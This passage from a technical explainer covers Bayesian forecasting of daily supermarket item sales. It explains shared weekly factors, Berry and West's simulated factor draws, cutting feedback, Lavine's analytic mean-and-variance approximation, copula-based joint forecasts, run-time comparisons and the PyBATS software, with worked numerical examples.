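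2. Calculate the mean and variance of the linear predictor, $f_t = \mathbf{F}_t'\mathbf{a}_t$ and $q_t = \mathbf{F}_t'\mathbf{R}_t\mathbf{F}_t$. The list $\mathbf{F}_t$ includes the day's factor.
3. Find the conjugate prior that gives the linear predictor this mean and variance. A conjugate prior keeps its form when Bayes' rule adds an observation, so only its parameters change.
4. Forecast the day's sales from this prior.
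5. Observe the sales, update the parameters and calculate the linear predictor's new mean $g_t$ and variance $p_t$.
6. Pass the change back to the coefficients.

The last step uses linear Bayes, a method that needs only means and variances:

$$\mathbf{m}_t = \mathbf{a}_t + \frac{\mathbf{R}_t\mathbf{F}_t}{q_t}(g_t - f_t), \qquad \mathbf{C}_t = \mathbf{R}_t - \frac{\mathbf{R}_t\mathbf{F}_t\mathbf{F}_t'\mathbf{R}_t}{q_t}\left(1 - \frac{p_t}{q_t}\right).$$

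The vector $\mathbf{R}_t\mathbf{F}_t/q_t$ contains the slopes from regressing each coefficient on the linear predictor $\lambda_t$. A coefficient that accounts for much of the uncertainty in $\lambda_t$ therefore changes a lot when the day's sales are far from the forecast, while one that is already estimated precisely hardly changes.

For a Poisson count, the conjugate prior is a gamma distribution for the mean $\mu_t$, with parameters $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. (This $\beta_t$ is unrelated to the loading.) Matching the two moments means solving

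$$f_t = \psi(\alpha_t) - \log\beta_t, \qquad q_t = \psi'(\alpha_t),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and $\psi'$ is its own derivative. A few rounds of Newton's method give the answer. The forecast distribution is negative binomial with mean $\alpha_t/\beta_t$. After a count of $y_t$, the parameters become $\alpha_t + y_t$ and $\beta_t + 1$, so

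$$g_t = \psi(\alpha_t + y_t) - \log(\beta_t + 1), \qquad p_t = \psi'(\alpha_t + y_t).$$

For example, an item's Poisson part might have a level of 1.0 and a loading of 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 and no correlation between them. This example omits the price term. On a Saturday with a known factor of 0.30, the store sells seven packets, so the Poisson count, which excludes the first packet, is 6.

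| Quantity | Before the count | After a count of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ | 21.3, 5.84 | 27.3, 6.84 |
| Expected count $\alpha/\beta$ | 3.65 | 3.99 |
| Mean of the linear predictor | 1.270 | 1.365 |
| Variance of the linear predictor | 0.048 | 0.037 |
| Level | 1.000 | 1.079 |
| Loading | 0.900 | 0.954 |

Both coefficients rise because the count was well above the forecast. The level rises more because it accounts for most of the variance of the linear predictor (0.040 of 0.048). The update also leaves the two coefficients with a correlation of about −0.09, since one busy Saturday can't show whether the item is popular in general or responds strongly to weekends. A daily random effect would make both increases smaller by raising $q_t$ to $q_t/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.4$, the same count raises the level by 0.062 instead of 0.079, because the random effect accounts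 for part of the excess as one-day variation.

In the yes/no part, the conjugate prior is a beta distribution for the probability of a sale. It gives the linear predictor a mean of $\psi(\alpha_t) - \psi(\beta_t)$ and a variance of $\psi'(\alpha_t) + \psi'(\beta_t)$, which the model sets equal to $f_t$ and $q_t$. The forecast probability is $\alpha_t/(\alpha_t+\beta_t)$. A day with a sale adds one to $\alpha_t$, and a day without a sale adds one to $\beta_t$. On a day without a sale, the Poisson part skips the last two steps, so its coefficients only become a little less certain overnight.

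### Fourteen days at a time

To forecast a single future day, the model repeats the first step until it reaches that day and then applies the next three. A retailer that orders stock once a week needs the distribution of total sales over the week, or the chance that stock runs out before the next delivery. Both depend on how sales on different days vary together, so single-day forecasts are not enough.

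Berry and West forecast several days ahead by simulating whole paths. They draw a sales figure for tomorrow from its forecast distribution, treat it as real data, update the model, and draw the next day's figure from the updated model. A path that starts with two strong days therefore continues from a higher level. A 14-day path takes 14 rounds of this cycle, and in their tests of items A and B they generated 5,000 paths every day. They can then calculate any summary, such as the number of days without a sale, by counting across the paths.

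### Draws of an uncertain factor

The cycle above requires a number for the factor, but the aggregate model supplies a probability distribution. That is awkward because the linear predictor now contains a product of two unknowns, the loading and the factor, and the standard formulas cover only a sum of unknown coefficients times known predictors. Berry and West get round this by simulation. Their procedure for day $t$ begins the evening before:

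1. Each item model carries its coefficients forward to day $t$, independently of the others.
2. The aggregate model generates $S$ possible paths of the factor over the forecast period.
3. Each item model runs $S$ times, once for each path, treating that path as known. Each run produces one simulated path of the item's sales.
4. When the day's sales arrive, the item model calculates how probable each run had made the observed figure. These probabilities, scaled to sum to one, become the weights of the $S$ draws.
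5. Each run updates its coefficients by the usual cycle. The weighted average of the results gives the item's new mean vector and variance matrix.

The second step draws whole paths because errors in the weekly pattern persist. If the aggregate model underestimates the Saturday effect, it does so on both Saturdays of the fortnight, so a draw with a high first Saturday should usually have a high second one. Separate draws for each day would let such errors cancel, making the forecast range for two weeks' sales too narrow.

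At the end of each day, each item's model is again summarized by one mean vector and one variance matrix per part, regardless of the number of draws. The next evening's update starts from these summaries and a new set of factor paths.

### A reweighting with three draws

Suppose the aggregate model produces only three equally likely values for the Saturday factor $\phi$, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the Poisson count is again 6. To keep the arithmetic short, we first hold the item's level and loading at their means, so the log of the Poisson mean $\mu$ is $1.0 + 0.9\phi$. The probability of a count of 6 is $e^{-\mu}\mu^6/720$.

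| Factor draw | Log mean | Mean $\mu$ | Probability of a 6 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 2.97 | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 3.56 | 0.080 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 4.26 | 0.117 | 0.48 |

The three probabilities sum to 0.247, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. High sales are more likely on a day with heavy traffic, so the largest draw gains weight and the average factor rises from 0.30 to about 0.36.

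The full procedure also allows for uncertainty about the level and loading. It replaces the Poisson probability by the negative binomial one and updates the coefficients separately under each draw. With the standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 used earlier, the results are:

| Factor draw | Probability of a 6 | Weight | Updated level | Updated loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.22 | 1.102 | 0.923 |
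| 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.33 | 1.079 | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.45 | 1.053 | 0.959 |
| Weighted average | | | 1.072 | 0.949 |

If traffic was light (0.1), a count of 6 is stronger evidence about the item's general popularity, so most of the change goes to the level. If traffic was heavy (0.5), the count is less surprising and more of the change goes to the loading. The new variance matrix is the average of the variances within the runs plus the spread of the updated means between them. Here the spread adds only about 1% to the variance of the level, even though the three draws are much further apart than draws of a well-estimated factor would be.

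In practice the weights are usually close to equal, because one day's sales of a supermarket item are weak evidence about how busy the store was. Suppose the factor has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is a precision of 400. A Poisson count with a mean of 10 and a loading of 1 adds about 10 to that precision, or 2.5%. For an item selling thousands of units a day, a handful of draws could have nearly all the weight, and the average would depend on very few runs. The usual check, which West gives for a related class of models, is the effective sample size $1/\sum_s w_s^2$, where $w_s$ is the weight of draw $s$. It equals $S$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. For the weights in the second table it is 2.8 out of 3.

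### Decoupling and recoupling

Once the item models have the factor paths, they run separately, which Berry and West call decoupling. A retailer can therefore send the paths to a thousand processors and run a thousand items at once.

The items come back together in the forecasts, because every item model receives the same draws. In draw 17, say, Saturday may be unusually busy, and it is busy for spaghetti, macaroni and penne alike. Adding up the items' simulated sales within each draw gives a forecast of their total that allows for this common movement. Lavine and colleagues give the resulting covariance. With a single factor, the linear predictors of items $i$ and $j$ have covariance

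$$\text{Cov}(\lambda_{i,t},\lambda_{j,t}) = \bar\beta_{i,t}\,\bar\beta_{j,t}\,\text{Var}(\phi_t),$$

where $\bar\beta_{i,t}$ is the expected loading of item $i$. Two items with positive loadings move together, and an item with a negative loading moves against them. If the aggregate model knew the factor exactly, the covariance would be zero, although both items would still peak on Saturday. The link concerns shared error in the forecasts, which is separate from the shared pattern.

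That link is slight for any two items, but its effect on total sales grows with the number of items. Suppose every item has expected sales of 3 units and a loading of 1, the factor has a standard deviation of 0.05, and sales otherwise vary as Poisson counts. The table compares the standard deviation of total sales when all items share the same factor draws and when each item has its own.

| Number of items | Expected total | Same draws | Separate draws |
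|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 51 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 160 | 55 |

For 17 items the choice hardly matters. With 1,000 items, separate draws would make the forecast of the total look about three times as precise as it is, and a warehouse that set its safety stock from that forecast would run short far too often. PyBATS has a function that can draw joint forecasts for the whole set. Its *latent factor fxns* page describes the function as a way to "recouple" separate models that share a factor. According to the page, using simulated factor values is more accurate than summarizing the factor by its mean and variance, but slower.

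Recoupling applies only to the forecasts. When the day's sales arrive, each item's model weights the draws of the shared factor using only that item's sales count, and nothing reconciles the weights across items. For example, the spaghetti model may give most weight to draws that imply a busy day and the penne model to draws that imply a quiet one, even though both items were on sale in the same store that day.

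West describes a family of models for share prices that does include that step. In these models, each series can help predict others on the same day. After every observation, the models combine all the series in one joint calculation and then split the result back into separate pieces. In an analysis of 401 series, day-ahead forecasts for three example stocks were better calibrated with the joint step, and West considers it essential in practice. This is a reason not to drop the step by default, but share prices influence each other in many ways at once, while the pasta items here share a single factor that the aggregate model already estimates well.

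### A one-way flow of information

The factor is passed from the aggregate model to the item models, but item sales are not used to update it. If every pasta item sells badly on a Saturday, each item model updates its own coefficients, but the aggregate model updates the store's Saturday effect using only total sales. Under ordinary Bayesian inference, each item's sales would also count as evidence about the factor.

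Statisticians study this arrangement under the name of cutting feedback. They divide a model into modules and stop information from flowing from one to another. In the notation used here, with $\mathcal{D}_0$ for the data in the aggregate model, $\mathbf{y}_i$ for item $i$'s sales and $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ for its coefficients, the cut distribution is

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\phi, \boldsymbol{\theta}_i) = p(\phi \mid \mathcal{D}_0)\; p(\boldsymbol{\theta}_i \mid \phi, \mathbf{y}_i).$$

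The first factor is exactly what the upstream analysis produced on its own (*Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, 2025). Uncertainty about $\phi$ still reaches the item through the second factor. The result is a valid probability distribution. However, it differs from the standard posterior, in which every module influences every other (*A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, 2022).

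Berry and West's procedure is slightly less strict than a full cut, which would weight the draws equally when averaging the item's coefficients. They instead weight each draw by how well it predicted the item's sales, so the item's count informs the factor within that item and day. These weights are not passed to other items, and the next day's draws come from the aggregate model alone. In the three-draw example, equal weights would have given a level of 1.078 and a loading of 0.945, compared with 1.072 and 0.949. The difference is small even though the draws are widely spread, which suggests that the choice of weights matters little for a supermarket item.

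*Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists several good reasons to cut feedback, among them keeping a faulty module from corrupting a sound one and reducing computation. The first reason applies in a store, where some of the thousands of automated item models will be wrong on any given day. For example, an item model has no information about an empty shelf or a wrongly recorded price, and could attribute the effect of either to a quiet day. *Cutting Feedback in Misspecified Copula Models* (2023) explains that in a joint analysis such a fault can distort inference about shared parameters even when the first module is correct.

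Berry and West base their argument on the second reason. They aim to avoid a large multivariate model that would need intensive simulation, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, every time new data arrive. Berry and colleagues make the same argument for the later version, in which computation again grows in proportion to the number of items. Because the factor is simulated, computation also grows in proportion to the number of draws. Lavine and colleagues used 200 draws in a comparison of computing methods and expected a real application to need many more. For 10,000 items with two parts each, 200 draws mean four million small updates a night for one store. Lavine and colleagues therefore looked for formulas that avoid drawing the factor.

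Cutting feedback does not always save time. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Cut-Bayesian Posterior Computation* (2024) describes cut distributions as generally a heavy computational burden, because the second module may need a long simulation for every draw from the first. Berry and West avoid these long simulations because each run of an item model uses the short conjugate cycle.

How much information does the cut throw away? In one simple case, none. Suppose the items' sales are independent Poisson counts with means $c_i e^{\phi}$, where the $c_i$ are known and every loading is 1. The likelihood of the factor is then

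$$\prod_i e^{-c_i e^{\phi}}\,(c_i e^{\phi})^{y_i} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\phi \sum_i y_i - e^{\phi}\sum_i c_i\Big),$$

which depends on the sales only through their total. Once the aggregate model has used the total, the separate counts have nothing to add about $\phi$. When loadings differ, the relevant quantity becomes $\sum_i \beta_i y_i$, a total that gives more weight to responsive items. If half of a store's 60 units come from items with a loading of 0.5 and half from items with a loading of 1.5, the separate counts carry about 25% more information about a small change in the factor than the plain total does. That would cut the factor's standard error by about a tenth, a modest gain on an estimate that is already much more precise than any item could produce alone.

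The cut is more harmful if the aggregate model is wrong. The theory mostly sets this case aside. For example, *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) follows the usual practice of assuming that the first module is sound and any error is in the second. A store's aggregate model could easily lack a term for a local festival. Updating the item models cannot correct this omission; it can only adjust their loadings. If most loadings in a category rise together over a few weeks, the most likely explanation is that the factor has become too weak, but the procedure cannot use that information to correct the factor, so a retailer would have to monitor the loadings separately.

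A related approximation is Lavine and colleagues' statement that the factor and the item's coefficients are independent at the start of each day. Strictly, they are dependent. If the aggregate model has underestimated the Saturday effect for months, an item that follows the store's pattern will have acquired too high a loading to compensate. The forecast uses the product of the two, which may still be about right. But the model adds their uncertainties as though their errors were unrelated, so it can overstate the uncertainty of a Saturday forecast that past Saturdays have already made precise.

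### The item inside the total

Cutting feedback is usually described for two modules with separate data. In a store the data overlap, because each item's sales are part of the total. A packet of spaghetti counts once in the item model and again, through the total, in the factor that the item model receives. This overlap also weakens the cut's protection. The cut stops a faulty item model from distorting the factor, but an unusual bulk order still affects the factor through the total.

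A simplified example shows how much a forecaster can understate the variance by counting an item's sales twice. Suppose all items have the same Saturday effect and their sales are independent Poisson counts. The forecaster estimates the effect once from total sales and once from the item's own sales, then combines the two estimates as if they were independent. If the item makes up a share $s$ of the total, the true variance of the combined estimate is $(1+3s)/(1+s)$ times the variance the forecaster would report.

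| Item | Share of the total | Reported standard error too small by |
|---|---|---|
| A, in an aggregate of 60 units a day | 1.5% | 1% |
| B, in the same aggregate | 16% | 11% |
| One of two equal items | 50% | 23% |
| The only item | 100% | 29% |

The effect is negligible for most of a store's items, noticeable for a best-seller in a small category, and serious when the aggregate contains only two or three items. Total sales may then also be too low to show the weekly pattern clearly, in which case the factor loses its main advantage.

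Berry and West's procedure uses factor draws from the evening before, so an item's sales on Saturday can't affect the factor that the item model uses that day. Those sales enter the aggregate model that night and have a small influence on the factor from then on. If item B sells 40 packets instead of 10 in a store that normally sells 60 in all, the logarithm of the total rises by 0.41. With 28 Saturdays on record, the estimated Saturday effect moves by roughly 0.015 at most.

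The PyBATS software instead stores two versions of each factor. It uses the one estimated before the day's total arrives for forecasting, and the one estimated afterwards for updating the item models. The later version is a better estimate of how busy the store was, but it is based partly on the item's own sales for that day. This matters little for a weekly factor, because one day barely changes the estimated pattern. PyBATS can also use total sales themselves as a factor, in which case it updates the item model using the actual total, which includes all of the item's sales.

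Suppose that one item accounts for half of a category's sales and ten others for 5% each. Every item's true loading on store traffic is 1. On the log scale, traffic has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each item's independent variation has a standard deviation of 0.3. An ordinary regression of each item's log sales on the log of total sales would give the dominant item a loading of about 1.31 and each of the others about 0.69, because the total partly follows the dominant item's independent variation. If the aggregate model then forecast 20% more sales because of heavier traffic, the dominant item's forecast would rise by 27% and the others' by 13%, when all should rise by 20%.

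A retailer can avoid the overlap by leaving the item out of the total used to estimate its factor. This requires an extra aggregate model for each item left out, but only a few large sellers would need one. Estimating the factor from the number of customers entering the store, instead of from sales, would remove the overlap for every item. In an ordinary category, the items with the largest overlap sell enough to show a weekly pattern on their own, so an independent model is also reasonable for them.

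## Can the calculation avoid simulating the factor?

Most of the nightly work in Berry and West's procedure comes from running each item model once for every draw of the factor. The procedure then reduces the results to a single mean vector and variance matrix. Lavine and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by summarizing the factor with a mean and a variance before it reaches the item model, so each item needs only one run. Forecasts that involve several items or days still use random draws, but these come at the end and need no further model updates.

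### A mean and a variance in place of the draws

For one item, the linear predictor on day $t$ is $\boldsymbol\gamma_t'\mathbf{f}_t + \boldsymbol\beta_t'\boldsymbol\phi_t$, the item's own terms plus its loadings times the shared factors. The item model supplies the coefficients' means, $\mathbf{a}_\gamma$ and $\mathbf{a}_\beta$, and their variance matrix $\mathbf{R}_t$, whose block for the loadings is $\mathbf{R}_\beta$. The aggregate model supplies the factors' mean $\mathbf{b}$ and variance matrix $\mathbf{B}$. As before, the method assumes the factors and the coefficients are independent at the start of the day.

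The derivation starts by holding the factor at one value. The linear predictor then has mean $\mathbf{a}_\gamma'\mathbf{f}_t + \mathbf{a}_\beta'\boldsymbol\phi_t$, and averaging over the possible values of the factor gives

$$f_t = \mathbf{a}_\gamma'\mathbf{f}_t + \mathbf{a}_\beta'\mathbf{b}.$$

The variance has two sources. One is the uncertainty that remains when the factor is fixed, averaged over the factor's possible values. The other is the movement of the predictor's mean as the factor varies. Together they give

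$$q_t = \bar{\mathbf{F}}_t'\mathbf{R}_t\bar{\mathbf{F}}_t + \mathbf{a}_\beta'\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{a}_\beta + \text{tr}(\mathbf{R}_\beta\mathbf{B}),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{F}}_t$ stacks the item's predictors on the factor's mean, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The first term is the item model's variance with the factor fixed at its mean. The term $\mathbf{a}_\beta'\mathbf{B}\mathbf{a}_\beta$ adds the uncertainty about the factor, scaled by the loadings. The trace term arises because the loadings and the factor are both uncertain, and their errors multiply.

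Suppose an item's level has mean 1.0 and variance 0.02, and its loading has mean 0.9 and variance 0.04. The level and loading have zero covariance. The factor has mean 0.30 and variance 0.01. The linear predictor's mean is $1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 1.27$, and its variance has four parts.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
| Loading | 0.30² × 0.04 | 0.0036 |
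| Factor | 0.9² × 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| Loading and factor together | 0.04 × 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.0321 |

With a known factor, the variance would be 0.0236, so the two extra terms raise it by 36%. If this is the Poisson part of an item model, the variance of the forecast count rises by only 3%, from 3.91 to 4.03, because most of the variation in a count of three or four is chance. For an item with an expected count of 100, the same uncertainty about the factor would raise the forecast variance by about 25%.

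A factor variance of 0.01 is also high. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with roughly 0.044 for a Saturday effect estimated from half a year of the small, noisy aggregate described earlier. At 0.044, the extra terms add about 7% to the variance of the linear predictor and well under 1% to the variance of the count. A retailer forecasting one slow item could treat the factor as known, and the forecast would barely change. The uncertainty matters for fast sellers and for sums over many items.

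### One update instead of many

The day's update has the same steps as in a model with a known factor. Because the factor is independent of the coefficients, the covariance between the coefficients and the linear predictor is $\mathbf{R}_t\bar{\mathbf{F}}_t$. The linear Bayes formulas therefore apply with $\bar{\mathbf{F}}_t$ in place of $\mathbf{F}_t$ and the larger $q_t$ in the denominator.

The three-draw example, in which the factor could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, offers a check. Those values have a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0267. With the level and loading from that example, $q_t$ is 0.0721, and a count of 6 leads to these results:

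| | Three weighted runs | One run with the factor's mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Updated level | 1.072 | 1.073 |
| Updated loading | 0.949 | 0.949 |

The two methods agree to within 0.001, even though the three values are much further apart than draws of a real weekly factor would be. Both the single run and the weights on the three draws also indicate that the factor was probably about 0.34 that day.

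Lavine (2020), in *Bayesian Computation for Variable Selection and Multivariate Forecasting in Dynamic Models*, describes the strategy for these models as variational Bayes. Variational Bayes methods replace a posterior distribution that is too complicated to calculate with a simpler one chosen to be close to it.

The formulas for $f_t$ and $q_t$ are exact under the independence assumption, whatever the shape of the factor's distribution. The approximation comes from using only that distribution's mean and variance. It loses little for a weekly effect from a normal aggregate model, whose distribution has a single, nearly symmetric peak, but it would lose more if the distribution had two separate peaks. Suppose a street festival has an even chance of taking place on Saturday, and the factor will be 0.6 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For an item with a log mean of 4.0 on an ordinary day and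 a loading of 1, expected sales are then either 55 or 99 packets. A forecast based on the factor's mean and variance would centre on about 75, which is unlikely in either case. Simulating draws of the factor would preserve both peaks.

### Covariance between two items

The same reasoning links items. If the factor is held at one value, the linear predictors of items $i$ and $j$ are independent, because each item model has its own coefficients. Any covariance must come from the movement of their means with the factor:

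$$\text{Cov}(\lambda_{i,t},\lambda_{j,t}) = \text{Cov}(\mathbf{a}_{\beta,i}'\boldsymbol\phi_t,\ \mathbf{a}_{\beta,j}'\boldsymbol\phi_t) = \mathbf{a}_{\beta,i}'\,\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{a}_{\beta,j}.$$

This extends the earlier single-factor formula to any number of factors. In the soda model, each item has seven weekday loadings, but on any one day only that weekday's entry in the factor list is uncertain. All but one of the weekly-pattern entries of $\mathbf{B}$ are therefore zero, and the formula reduces to a product of two loadings and one variance.

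Suppose a second item shares the factor in the worked example and has a mean loading of 1.2. The covariance between the two items' linear predictors is $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 1.2 = 0.0108$. If the second item's level and loading have the same variances as the first's, the correlation between the linear predictors is 0.31. The correlation between the two counts is only about 0.04, because most of the variation in each count comes from independent chance purchases.

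These covariances add up across a store. The earlier example had 1,000 items, each with expected sales of 3 units and a loading of 1, and the factor had a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of total sales is approximately $3{,}000 + 3{,}000^2 \times 0.05^2 = 25{,}500$, which gives the standard deviation of 160 without simulation.

The formula also applies within a dynamic count mixture model. The yes/no part and the Poisson part of one item respond to the same factor, so the covariance of their linear predictors is the product of their two mean loadings and the factor's variance. Simulation includes this covariance automatically because each draw of the factor enters both parts, but a calculation based on means and variances has to add it explicitly.

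### Joining separate forecasts with a copula

A variance is enough for a rough margin of error on total sales, but a store that wants the probability of selling out of both spaghetti and sauce needs a full joint distribution. A copula builds one by combining each item model's forecast distribution with the covariances from the formula above.

A copula is a joint distribution for percentiles. Any quantity with a continuous distribution can be restated as its percentile in that distribution, and percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution looked like. What remains after the conversion is the way the quantities move together. Sklar's theorem, as stated in vinecopulas' *Bivariate Copulas*, a software tutorial, says that every joint distribution function $F$ can be written as

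$$F(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1),\ldots,F_n(x_n)\big),$$

where $F_1,\ldots,F_n$ are the distribution functions of the separate variables and $C$ is the copula. The theorem also works in the other direction, so a forecaster can choose the separate distributions first and then join them with any copula.

Lavine and colleagues use a normal copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from a multivariate normal distribution. To produce one joint draw for a set of items with Poisson counts, the calculation has five steps:

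1. For each item, find the gamma distribution of the Poisson mean that matches $f_t$ and $q_t$.
2. Turn the covariances between the linear predictors into correlations, and draw one set of normal values with those correlations.
3. Convert each normal value to its percentile.
4. Read off the Poisson mean at that percentile of the item's gamma distribution.
5. Draw each item's count from a Poisson distribution with that mean.

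The table follows one draw for the two items above.

| Step | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Percentile | 84% | 69% |
| Poisson mean at that percentile | 4.26 | 4.32 |
| Simulated count | 5 | 3 |

Because the normal values are correlated, a high percentile for one item tends to come with a high percentile for the other. Over many draws, each item's counts still follow exactly the negative binomial distribution forecast by its own model. If the forecaster instead drew the log means directly from a multivariate normal distribution, the correlations would be similar, but each item's forecast would change slightly in a joint forecast. A planner could then find two different probabilities of selling out of the same item on the same day. The yes/no part uses the same procedure, with a beta distribution for the probability of a sale in place of the gamma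 distribution.

Under a normal copula with any correlation below 1, the chance that a second item's sales are extreme when the first item's are falls towards zero as the threshold for an extreme rises. The forecast could therefore understate the risk of a day on which a snowstorm empties the whole store. PyBATS also offers a t copula, with nine degrees of freedom by default. At a correlation of 0.31, this keeps the chance from falling below about 4%, however high the threshold. The choice of copula can matter for a warehouse that supplies thousands of items, but for two slow sellers the Poisson variation would hide the difference.

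### Forecasts over several days

The copula can also join different days for one item. Its correlation matrix then needs the covariance between the item's linear predictors on two future days. With a single factor, and a level and loading that change only by random steps, the covariance between an earlier day $h$ and a later day $k$ is

$$v_\gamma + b_h b_k v_\beta + a_\beta^2\,\psi_{hk} + v_\beta\,\psi_{hk}.$$

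Here $v_\gamma$ and $v_\beta$ are the variances of the level and the loading on the earlier day, again with no covariance between them. The factor has means $b_h$ and $b_k$ on the two days, and its values on those days have covariance $\psi_{hk}$. The aggregate model therefore has to supply the factor's covariances across the forecast period as well as its daily variances.

In the worked example, tomorrow is a Saturday, and an error in the Saturday effect or the item's level affects the forecasts for both tomorrow and the following Saturday. With a discount factor of 0.99 for the item's coefficients and 0.999 for the weekly pattern, the correlation between the two days' linear predictors is about 0.97. For Saturday and the following Tuesday, it is about 0.53. An error in the level still moves both forecasts in the same direction, but a loading that is too high raises the Saturday forecast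 and lowers the Tuesday one. Errors in the Saturday and Tuesday effects also tend to have opposite signs, because the seven daily effects sum to zero.

Such correlations make a forecast of two weeks' total sales much more uncertain. Suppose all 14 days resemble the Saturday in the example, with an expected count of 3.6 and the same errors every day. The standard deviation of the total is then 11.5 units, compared with 7.5 if the days are treated as independent. This is an extreme case, since the errors on different days are never exactly the same. Still, a retailer that restocks every two weeks would run out more often than planned if it used the smaller figure.

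The daily random effect requires no extra work. It increases each day's variance and leaves the covariances unchanged, so a low $\rho$ weakens the correlation between days.

The saving in computation is greater for these path forecasts than for single-day forecasts. Simulating 200 paths of 14 days takes 2,800 small updates for each part of each item model every night. The copula method uses the means and variances for 14 days, one 14-by-14 matrix, and as many draws as the forecaster wants, none of which updates the model.

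### Run times for two soda items

Lavine and colleagues compared the methods on daily sales of two soda items in one grocery store. They updated the models over six months, using 200 draws of the factor in the simulated version. Part of the speed gain came from a look-up table, which stores solutions to the equations that turn a mean and variance into the parameters of a gamma or beta distribution. Without the table, the computer must solve these equations numerically for every draw.

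| Method | Seconds spent updating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated factor | 1,057 | – |
| Simulated factor with look-up table | 203 | 5.2 times |
| Factor's mean and variance | 1.3 | 156 times |

The headline speedup of about 810 times is the product of the last two figures. A retailer could get the first of these speedups by adding the table, without giving up simulation. Its size depends heavily on the software. The table removed 81% of the original running time, which suggests that the program spent most of its time on the numerical solver. With a faster solver, the table would save less time.

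The analytic method is 156 times faster because it does a single update instead of 200, one for each draw, so the speedup depends on the number of draws. With 2,000 draws, the simulation would take about ten times as long, while the analytic method would still take 1.3 seconds. Lavine and colleagues expected real applications to need many more than 200 draws, so the test probably understates the practical advantage.

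Divided over two items and about 180 days, these times come to 2.9 seconds per item per day for simulation, 0.56 seconds with the table and less than 0.004 seconds for the analytic method. Scaled up roughly to a store with 10,000 items, one night's update on the same computer would take about eight hours by simulation, an hour and a half with the table, or 36 seconds with the analytic method. A chain could spread the simulation over many processors, because the item models run separately, but it would still need about eight hours of processor time per store every night.

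Forecast accuracy was nearly the same under the two approaches, which is reassuring about the approximation. But the simulated version is itself noisy, since the variance of 200 draws typically misses the true variance by about 10%. The test therefore compares two approximations with each other, with no exact answer to compare them with. It also covers only two soda items, which is a narrow sample. Lavine's dissertation reports three case studies in which the new techniques were several orders of magnitude faster than comparable multivariate models, with no loss of accuracy.

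The soda test is evidence about speed. Both versions used the same shared factor and item models, so their equal accuracy doesn't show whether the factor improved the forecasts. Testing that requires a comparison with independent models.

### Large covariance matrices

The analytic method avoids drawing the shared factor, but a joint forecast of many items then requires working with a large covariance matrix. To draw correlated normal values, a computer usually finds the Cholesky factor of this matrix, a triangular matrix that reproduces the original when multiplied by its own transpose. For $n$ variables, this takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations, and storing the matrix takes $n^2$ numbers.

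| Joint forecast | Variables | Arithmetic operations | Storage at 8 bytes a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, 14 days | 14 | about 900 | 1.6 kB |
| 1,000 items, one day | 1,000 | 330 million | 8 MB |
| 10,000 items, one day | 10,000 | 330 billion | 800 MB |
| 10,000 items, 14 days | 140,000 | 900 trillion | 157 GB |

The first two are easy on any computer. The last is too large for the memory of an ordinary machine, and each store would need a new matrix every night. Updating the models doesn't involve this matrix, so the problem arises only in joint forecasts.

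All the covariance between items comes from a few factors, so the full matrix contains little information beyond the loadings and $\mathbf{B}$. The forecaster can therefore avoid the problem by drawing one random error for each factor, multiplying it by each item's mean loading, and adding an independent error with the item's remaining variance. In the example with two items, the factor contributes 0.0081 and 0.0144 to the variances, and each item has 0.0240 left over. Scaling the sums by the items' standard deviations gives normal values with exactly the required correlation of 0.31. The work then grows in proportion to the number of items. This method still draws the factors, but only for the final forecast, and the draws require no model updates.

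### The PyBATS package

PyBATS, which Lavine wrote as a doctoral student at Duke University with support from 84.51°, carries out most of the calculations described here. It uses the factor's mean and variance by default. Its main function, which runs through a sales history and produces forecasts for the chosen dates, doesn't accept simulated factor values. A user who wants Berry and West's original method has to write the daily loop and pass the simulated values to the separate update and forecast functions. Comparing the two methods on a retailer's own data therefore takes some programming.

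PyBATS can also share factors other than the weekly pattern. It can use a predictor's estimated effect in one model as a factor in another, or average the estimates from several models, giving more weight to the more precise ones. An example in its documentation uses four models' forecasts of quarterly US inflation as four factors in a fifth model. The loadings start at 0.25 each, so the fifth model begins with a plain average of the forecasts. It accounts for the uncertainty in each forecast and adjusts the weights as inflation figures arrive.

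The *PyBATS* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, also mentions a safeguard that stops the variance of the coefficients from growing too large when the discount factors are low. This makes the models more robust, but the software's results can then differ from those of the plain discount equations.

The software shows little sign of recent maintenance. In June 2026, PyPI still offered version 0.0.5, which the developer had built with Python 3.7.7. Support for Python 3.7 ended in 2023. The package installs on any version of Python 3, but it may not run correctly with current versions of the numerical libraries it depends on. A retailer adopting it would probably need to test it against known results and maintain its own copy.

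PyPI's *Welcome to pybats-detection* describes an add-on to PyBATS, written by other developers, that looks for outliers and structural changes in a time series. It accepts only PyBATS's normal dynamic linear models, so it could monitor an aggregate model of log sales but not the item models for counts. An unnoticed fault in the aggregate model would affect every item. The latest release listed on the *pybats-detection* page of piwheels, a Python package index, dates from October 2022.

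## How much accuracy did a shared weekly factor add?

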